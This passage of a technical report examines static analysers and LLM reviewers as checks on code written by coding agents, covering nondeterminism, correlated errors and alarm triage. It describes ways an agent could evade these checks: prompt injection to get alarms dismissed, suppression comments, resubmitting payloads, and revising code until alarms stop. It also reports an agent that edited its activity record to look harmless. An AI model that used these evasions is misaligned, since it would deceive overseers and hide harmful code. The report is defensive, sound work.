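AI Scan also skips pull requests from forks, which are separate copies of a project, and from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. These are two of the more likely routes for hostile code, because outsiders usually contribute through forks and a malicious package can arrive in an update.

On October 28, 2026, GitHub released a version that examines a whole project. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that explores the code within a fixed time limit, focuses on the parts most likely to contain vulnerabilities and leaves out anything CodeQL has already reported. The agent examines only the latest code on the main branch, so it does not check changes before they are merged.

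CodeQL has also begun to scan applications that use AI, which is a different task from checking code written by AI. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) introduced a query for JavaScript and TypeScript programs that looks for injection into the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model.

### Known malware and new payloads

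Most of these checks look for mistakes. By default, CodeQL runs 497 security queries covering 170 types of weakness, according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026). A program that steals the contact list may contain none of the usual mistakes. CodeQL can look for payloads if it has suitable queries, such as those written for npm packages in GENIE.

According to GitHub's documentation on *risks and mitigations* for its agent, the dependency check compares each new dependency with a database of security warnings to find known malware and serious vulnerabilities. This can stop an agent from installing a package that somebody has already reported, but it would not have helped in the first hours after attackers published the malicious versions of LiteLLM.

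### What about Android apps?

None of these three studies ran an Android analyser, so their results are weak evidence of how well FlowDroid would find a theft in an app that a language model wrote. Such an app would call the same Android methods that FlowDroid lacks rules for, so those failures would probably remain.

But a team that uses a coding agent has the source code, which an app store usually lacks. Here is a harmless fragment of an app before and after the developer's tools rename its methods:

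```text
source code:     if allowed_file(name): store(name)
finished app:    if a(b): c(b)
```

A data-flow analyser treats the two lines the same way, but a person or a language model can guess from the first line that the app checks the file's name before storing it.

*Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) presents PySeType, a tool that uses these clues. It follows the possible paths through a Python program, as a static analyser does, and at each step asks a language model to describe what a value means, such as "file path from user". It raises an alarm if that kind of value reaches an operation where it could do harm.

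In one example, a web application passed a file path from a user to a library function called `to_markdown`. CodeQL and Bandit missed the vulnerability because they had no rule identifying `to_markdown` as a function that reads a file. The language model could infer this from the names. In another program, CodeQL failed to recognise a safety check called `allowed_file`, which could lead to a false alarm.

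On a collection of known vulnerabilities, 87% of PySeType's alarms were correct. In 103 popular projects, it also found 15 apparently new vulnerabilities, and developers have confirmed nine of them. The largest project took about 14 hours to analyse.

But names can be misleading. If `allowed_file` accepted every file, its name would still make the code look safe. Comments can mislead in the same way, so a tool that learns from either loses some of a conventional analyser's protection against an author who makes unsafe code look safe. A cautious reviewer could use names to decide where to look, but not dismiss a warning because a name is reassuring.

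### Build files and change history

Build files list the exact packages and versions that go into a program, so a checker can look up each package in a list of known malware before anybody installs it. In a finished app, by contrast, the libraries sit alongside the developer's own code, sometimes under obfuscated names, and an analyser may have difficulty distinguishing the two.

The source code may still differ from what users run. In the XZ attack, a crucial build script was in the released package but missing from the public repository, so scanning only the repository would have missed it. A team can guard against this by building the program from the checked source and comparing the result with the release. The comparison works only if the build produces the same file every time, which many projects do not ensure.

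A team can look for new data flows or capabilities by comparing the code with an earlier version from the change history. If people keep good records, the history also shows what task each change was for. An app store can compare a finished app with its previous version, but it sees all the changes at once and seldom knows why the developer made each one.

History also helps with an attack spread over several changes that each look harmless alone. The first change may add a function that reads the contacts, and the last may connect it to the network, so someone has to scan the combined result as well as each change. In the British test of Mythos 5, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless, so a team should keep a copy of the records that its coding agent cannot change.

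## Is the check really deterministic and independent of the agent?

A check is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same input and settings. Researchers looked for results that varied between identical runs in a range of popular static analysers, and found them in most. Static analysers have a reputation for determinism because they apply fixed rules, while a language model's output is usually partly random. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025), for instance, lists determinism among the advantages of its static checks.

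### Eight analysers out of twelve

Miao, Mordahl and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior in Static Analysis Tools*, tested 12 open-source tools and found that 8 gave varying results. They had also searched the tools' bug reports and code changes for past cases and found none for three of the eight, where the problem had apparently gone unnoticed. They reported their findings to the developers, who confirmed them for five tools.

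Most of the past cases had one of three causes:

- **Concurrency.** An analyser may split its work between threads that run at the same time. If two threads update the same list of facts, one can overwrite what the other has just found, depending on which finishes first.
- **Assumed orderings.** Some data structures keep their contents in no fixed order. If an analyser works through one of these and gives up at some limit, the order decides which items it never reaches.
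- **Faulty analysis logic.** In theory, a taint tracker ends up with the same facts whatever order it works in, because it continues until it finds nothing new. A mistake in its rules can break this.

FlowDroid's results have also varied between runs, at least partly because of fixable bugs. Gadient (2017), in *Non-deterministic behavior with latest version of FlowDroid and Soot*, reported a very simple app in which FlowDroid sometimes found one flow and sometimes two. An early stage of the larger study, *An Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior and Its Causes*, found varying results in 11 configurations of FlowDroid and Soot, and traced some of them to a FlowDroid bug that its developers then fixed. Miao and colleagues also describe a repair of FlowDroid as a case study.

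The count of eight tools does not show how often users would run into the problem, because the researchers deliberately tried unusual settings. In *Non-deterministic results*, a bug report to Soot's developers, AnnabellaM (2024) describes running Soot five times on each of 112 small programs in 30 configurations. Results varied in 20 of the configurations, and whole groups of methods appeared in the call graph on one run but not the next. When a developer asked about more normal settings, AnnabellaM ran Soot on one of the affected programs with nearly every setting at its default, and the results did not vary.

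Amandroid's results varied much more on real apps. Zhang and colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same machine with the same settings. For one app from Google Play it reported 0, 3, 20, 28 and 43 flows, and for another 118, 126, 130 and 275. Someone who ran it once on the first app could have concluded that the app leaked nothing.

Variation on this scale would also make it unreliable to compare an analyser's results for two versions of a program. If Amandroid found 118 flows in the old version of the second app and 275 in the new one, a reviewer would have at least 157 new flows to explain, even if the two versions were identical. Before relying on an analyser, a team should run it several times on the same code, and then keep its version and settings fixed.

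### How much do language models vary?

The evidence on language models is less direct. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested a model on four web plugins with known vulnerabilities. The model found three of the four, with a detection rate of up to 63%, so repeated attempts seem to have missed even the easiest one more than a third of the time. Semgrep, with its free rules, found none of the four, and it might well miss them on every run.

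A lower temperature makes a model's output less random, but it may not make the model more accurate. Ryan and colleagues collected 73,150 responses about the indicators in malicious Python packages and found no meaningful association between temperature and how well the models did. This result describes average performance, and individual verdicts can change even if the average does not.

At temperature 0, a model always picks the word it rates as most likely, so in theory it should give the same verdict on the same code every time. But rounding can vary slightly with what else the server is processing, and this may change which word the model picks. A company can also replace or withdraw a model it hosts, while a team can keep a copy of an open-source analyser indefinitely.

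No published test seems to have compared how much the results of an analyser and an LLM reviewer vary over many runs on the same packages. Such a test would be useful, since Amandroid's results show that the analyser's would not always vary less.

### The same wrong answer every time

FlowDroid had no rule for one of the methods that puts a password into a web request, so it would miss that theft on every run. Testing the analyser itself helps find such gaps. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) used metamorphic testing, which gives a tool related versions of a program and checks that its answers are consistent. This exposed 14 new faults that caused misses or false alarms. Developers confirmed 11 and have fixed 9.

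Random misses are different. Suppose an LLM reviewer catches a particular payload in 63% of attempts, and each attempt is a fresh draw. Three attempts in a row would all miss it only about 5% of the time, so a team could run the reviewer three times and act on any alarm. (It would also collect the false alarms from all three runs.)

But randomness helps an agent that can try again. If the team reviews each submission once and the agent can resubmit the same payload, there is a 75% chance that at least one of three submissions passes. A deterministic analyser would return the same result all three times. However, anyone with a copy of a deterministic tool can find out in advance whether it will raise an alarm, and can rely on that result.

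### When do two checks fail together?

A team that uses both an analyser and an LLM reviewer hopes that each will catch what the other misses. This works best if they fail on different cases. Two checks are statistically independent if one is equally likely to miss a payload whether or not the other misses it.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of payloads that the two checks miss, and let r be the correlation between their misses. Then

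```text
share that both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )
```

To see why, we can score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The product of the two checks' scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the share that both miss. That average equals the product of the two average scores, p₁p₂, plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is r times the product of the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

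If each check misses 30% of payloads, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.21r. The table also shows the results for a team that acts only when both checks raise an alarm, in which case a payload gets through if either check misses it.

| Correlation between misses | Gets through if one alarm is enough | Gets through if both must raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 40.5% |
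| 1 (identical) | 30% | 30% |

When one alarm is enough, correlation between the checks makes the pair less useful, and at a correlation of 1 the second check adds nothing. Correlation reduces the number of missed payloads when both checks must raise an alarm, but the pair can never catch more than either check alone.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence problem

People have wrongly assumed independence before. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. The reliability calculation assumed that the versions would fail independently.

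*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, each working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

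Six of the versions never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle between the lines from one point to the other two. The points are in line if that angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson think such faults came from misunderstanding geometry rather than from an unclear specification. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

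In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. The shared mistakes came mostly from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification and appeared across languages and agents.

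Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed 387 tests, while a majority vote of three versions failed 131. More than two thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if the failures had been independent, a trio would have failed less than once in a million tests on average. Assuming independence would have exaggerated the benefit by a factor of several hundred.

### Language models that share mistakes

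An LLM reviewer may share the knowledge gaps of the agent whose code it reads. If the agent wrote a vulnerability because it failed to recognize a function as dangerous, a similar model will probably miss the danger too. In the FALCON experiments, feedback from a language model that read the code did not improve results on hidden tests, which is consistent with shared gaps but does not prove them.

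Choosing a reviewer model from another company only partly avoids shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for company and size, so the problem may grow as models improve.

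Two newer tests had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

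These figures can't be used directly in the formula for missed payloads. Two reviewers who both pass a malicious package have necessarily given the same wrong answer, because "safe" is the only wrong answer. The formula depends on how often they miss the same packages, and none of these tests involved packages. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models rarely all failed on the same question. A team could take advantage of this by acting on an alarm from any model, but it would also have to deal with every model's false alarms.

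### Has anyone measured an analyser against a language model?

Nobody seems to have published a correlation between the misses of an analyser and those of an LLM reviewer, but the large npm test described earlier gives enough information to calculate one. GuardDog and IntelGuard missed 166 of the same packages. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 40 in common, so the correlation is about 0.27.

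The same calculation for GuardDog and SocketAI gives about −0.05, or practically no correlation. Semgrep and CodeQL had a correlation of about 0.5 on the vulnerable programs that GPT-4o wrote. So in these tests, an analyser and a language model were less correlated than two analysers were. That is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because one test used malware and the other used accidental vulnerabilities.

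The real figure may be higher than 0.27. The experts who labelled the npm packages looked only at code that GuardDog or another static tool had flagged, so they could easily have discarded malware that both GuardDog and IntelGuard missed. But IntelGuard uses its own static analyser to choose what the model reads, so a model working alone might overlap less with GuardDog.

Both kinds of tool can also fail for the same reason. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared five specialised language model tools, two general agents and four static analysers on 265 known vulnerabilities. Incomplete information about what library functions do limited both the language model tools and the analysers, and accurate descriptions of a project's functions improved detection substantially. Both might therefore fail to detect a payload that passes through an obscure library.

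Most of the npm malware made no attempt to evade detection. An attacker who can run both tools can keep only the payloads that both miss, and then the average correlation does not predict how many will get through. The same is true of a coding agent that can run the team's checks itself.

### Lists and rules that a model wrote

Machine learning may have shaped what an analyser looks for, even if the analyser never runs a language model. In 2014 Rasthofer, Arzt and Bodden introduced SuSi, a tool that produces lists of Android sources and sinks. SuSi learns from a small share of Android's methods that people have labelled by hand, using features such as a method's name and the types of data it handles, then classifies the remaining methods. Its developers reported an accuracy of more than 92%.

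This gives a coding agent almost no influence, because SuSi classifies Android's own methods and finishes the list before anybody analyses the agent's app. The documented risk is ordinary error. If SuSi fails to recognise a method as a source, every tracker that uses the list will miss any data theft that starts there. People can read the list and correct it.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes IRIS, a newer system in which a language model infers the sources and sinks and a static analyser then uses them to search a whole project. If the model relied on names the agent chose, the agent could affect which functions the analyser treated as dangerous. This is a concern rather than a documented attack. A simple precaution would be to let the model add to a fixed list of sources and sinks but never remove anything from it.

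A language model can also write the rules themselves. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model*, present RuleLLM, which works as follows:

1. It extracts code and package details from known malware and groups similar pieces of code.
2. A language model drafts rules from samples of each group.
3. The model merges overlapping drafts into more general rules.
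4. A program tries to compile each rule. If that fails, the model uses the error message to repair it.

RuleLLM produced 452 YARA rules and 311 Semgrep rules. On a test set of 1,633 malicious packages and 500 popular harmless ones, they had a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 91.8%. The precision is misleadingly high because three quarters of the test packages were malicious. If the figures count packages, the rules must have flagged about 260 of the 500 harmless ones.

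The finished rules are fixed text, so an agent can't change their results by arguing, and the team has published them for anyone to inspect. The compilation step catches malformed rules, but a rule can compile and still match the wrong code. The rules may also miss what the model misses. If the model did not recognise some behaviour as harmful in the samples, it would write no rule for it, and an LLM reviewer built on the same model might miss the same behaviour. Nobody seems to have measured whether a model and an analyser miss more of the same problems when the model wrote the analyser's rules.

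### Letting a model sort the alarms

Analysers raise so many false alarms that many teams would like a language model to decide which alarms deserve attention. *Trusting the Tool* reports that such systems have removed most false alarms in industry while keeping recall high. It also reports that general coding agents can do the same job but risk dismissing real vulnerabilities. Semgrep's assistant, which used GPT-4 to filter alarms, reduced analysts' work by 20%, according to *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*.

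If the model can dismiss an alarm on its own, a payload is caught only when the analyser flags it and the model doesn't dismiss the alarm. The last column of the table above covers this case, where two independent checks that each miss 30% of payloads would together miss 51%. The real miss rate would often be lower, because a model shown a specific alarm may recognise a payload it would otherwise have overlooked.

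Using a model to sort the alarms also gives the agent a way to influence the outcome, because the model reads comments and names that the analyser ignores. Prompt injection is a documented attack, but its use by a coding agent to get an alarm dismissed is so far only a concern. A team could reduce the risk by letting the model rank alarms but not delete them, and by requiring a person to approve the dismissal of serious ones.

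The analyser's report can also influence the model. If the model reads that the analyser found nothing before it reviews the code, it may look less carefully, and the two verdicts are no longer separate evidence. Asking the model for its verdict before showing it the report would avoid this problem. *Trusting the Tool* points out that evaluations of systems combining an analyser and a model usually measure only the final result, without isolating how the model treats correct and incorrect evidence.

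### Comments that switch warnings off

A comment can change what the analyser reports, even though it does not change how data flows through the program. Many tools let a programmer suppress alarms by marking a line or method, or by listing exceptions in a separate file. Such marks can remain in compiled code. SpotBugs, for example, analyses Java bytecode but still obeys marks the programmer put in the source.

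Honest developers often suppress warnings. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) examined 1,425 open-source Java projects that used Spotbugs or its predecessor, Findbugs. They found 8,298 suppressed bug patterns in the configuration files of 168 projects and 2,943 in the source code of 91. They read samples by hand and found that false alarms explained only a minor share of the suppressions. In many other cases, the developers had silenced a warning about a weakness that they left in the code. Suppression is therefore poor evidence that a warning was wrong.

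A coding agent that may edit the source can add such a mark too, either to hide a payload or just to finish a task that a false alarm is blocking. The study covered projects written by people, so it does not show how often agents do this. To guard against it, a team can set Bandit or Semgrep to ignore suppression comments and keep the analyser's configuration where the agent cannot change it. If the team wants to allow exceptions, a person can approve each new one. Spotbugs marks include a field for a justification, but an agent can write a convincing one as easily as it writes code.

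### Revising until the alarms stop

Giving an agent the analyser's alarms can improve its code, but the analyser is then no longer useful as a check on that code. Suppose an agent writes 100 insecure programs and an analyser flags 60 of them. The agent revises those 60 until the alarms stop. It fixes 40, but the other 20 are still insecure and are now written in a way that the analyser doesn't detect. Together with the 40 that were never flagged, that leaves 60 insecure programs, none of which raises an alarm. The analyser's recall has fallen from 60% on the first drafts to 0% on the finished programs.

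This can all happen without the agent intending it. In the Semgrep experiments, counting alarms greatly overstated the improvement in security. The published safeguard, used in those experiments and in the FALCON study, is to judge the result with a check that was not used in the feedback.

A team could likewise show the agent one analyser's alarms and keep another analyser for the final check. The correlation of about 0.5 between Semgrep and CodeQL suggests that the second analyser would be only partly independent of the first, so tests that run the program may be a better choice. Running CodeQL again after GitHub's agent has revised a pull request in response to its alarms would probably add little, unless the second run used different queries. Saving the alarms from the first draft would also help, because a reviewer could use them to see where the agent changed its code to make an alarm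 go away.

The effect could last longer if a developer used the analyser in training, rewarding a model whenever its code raised no alarm. The model could then learn which kinds of insecure code the analyser overlooks and produce them in later tasks without running the tool. The feedback experiments did not test this, because they changed what the models read without training them. A developer who trains a model this way should avoid using the same analyser, with the same rules, to decide whether the model's code is safe to run.
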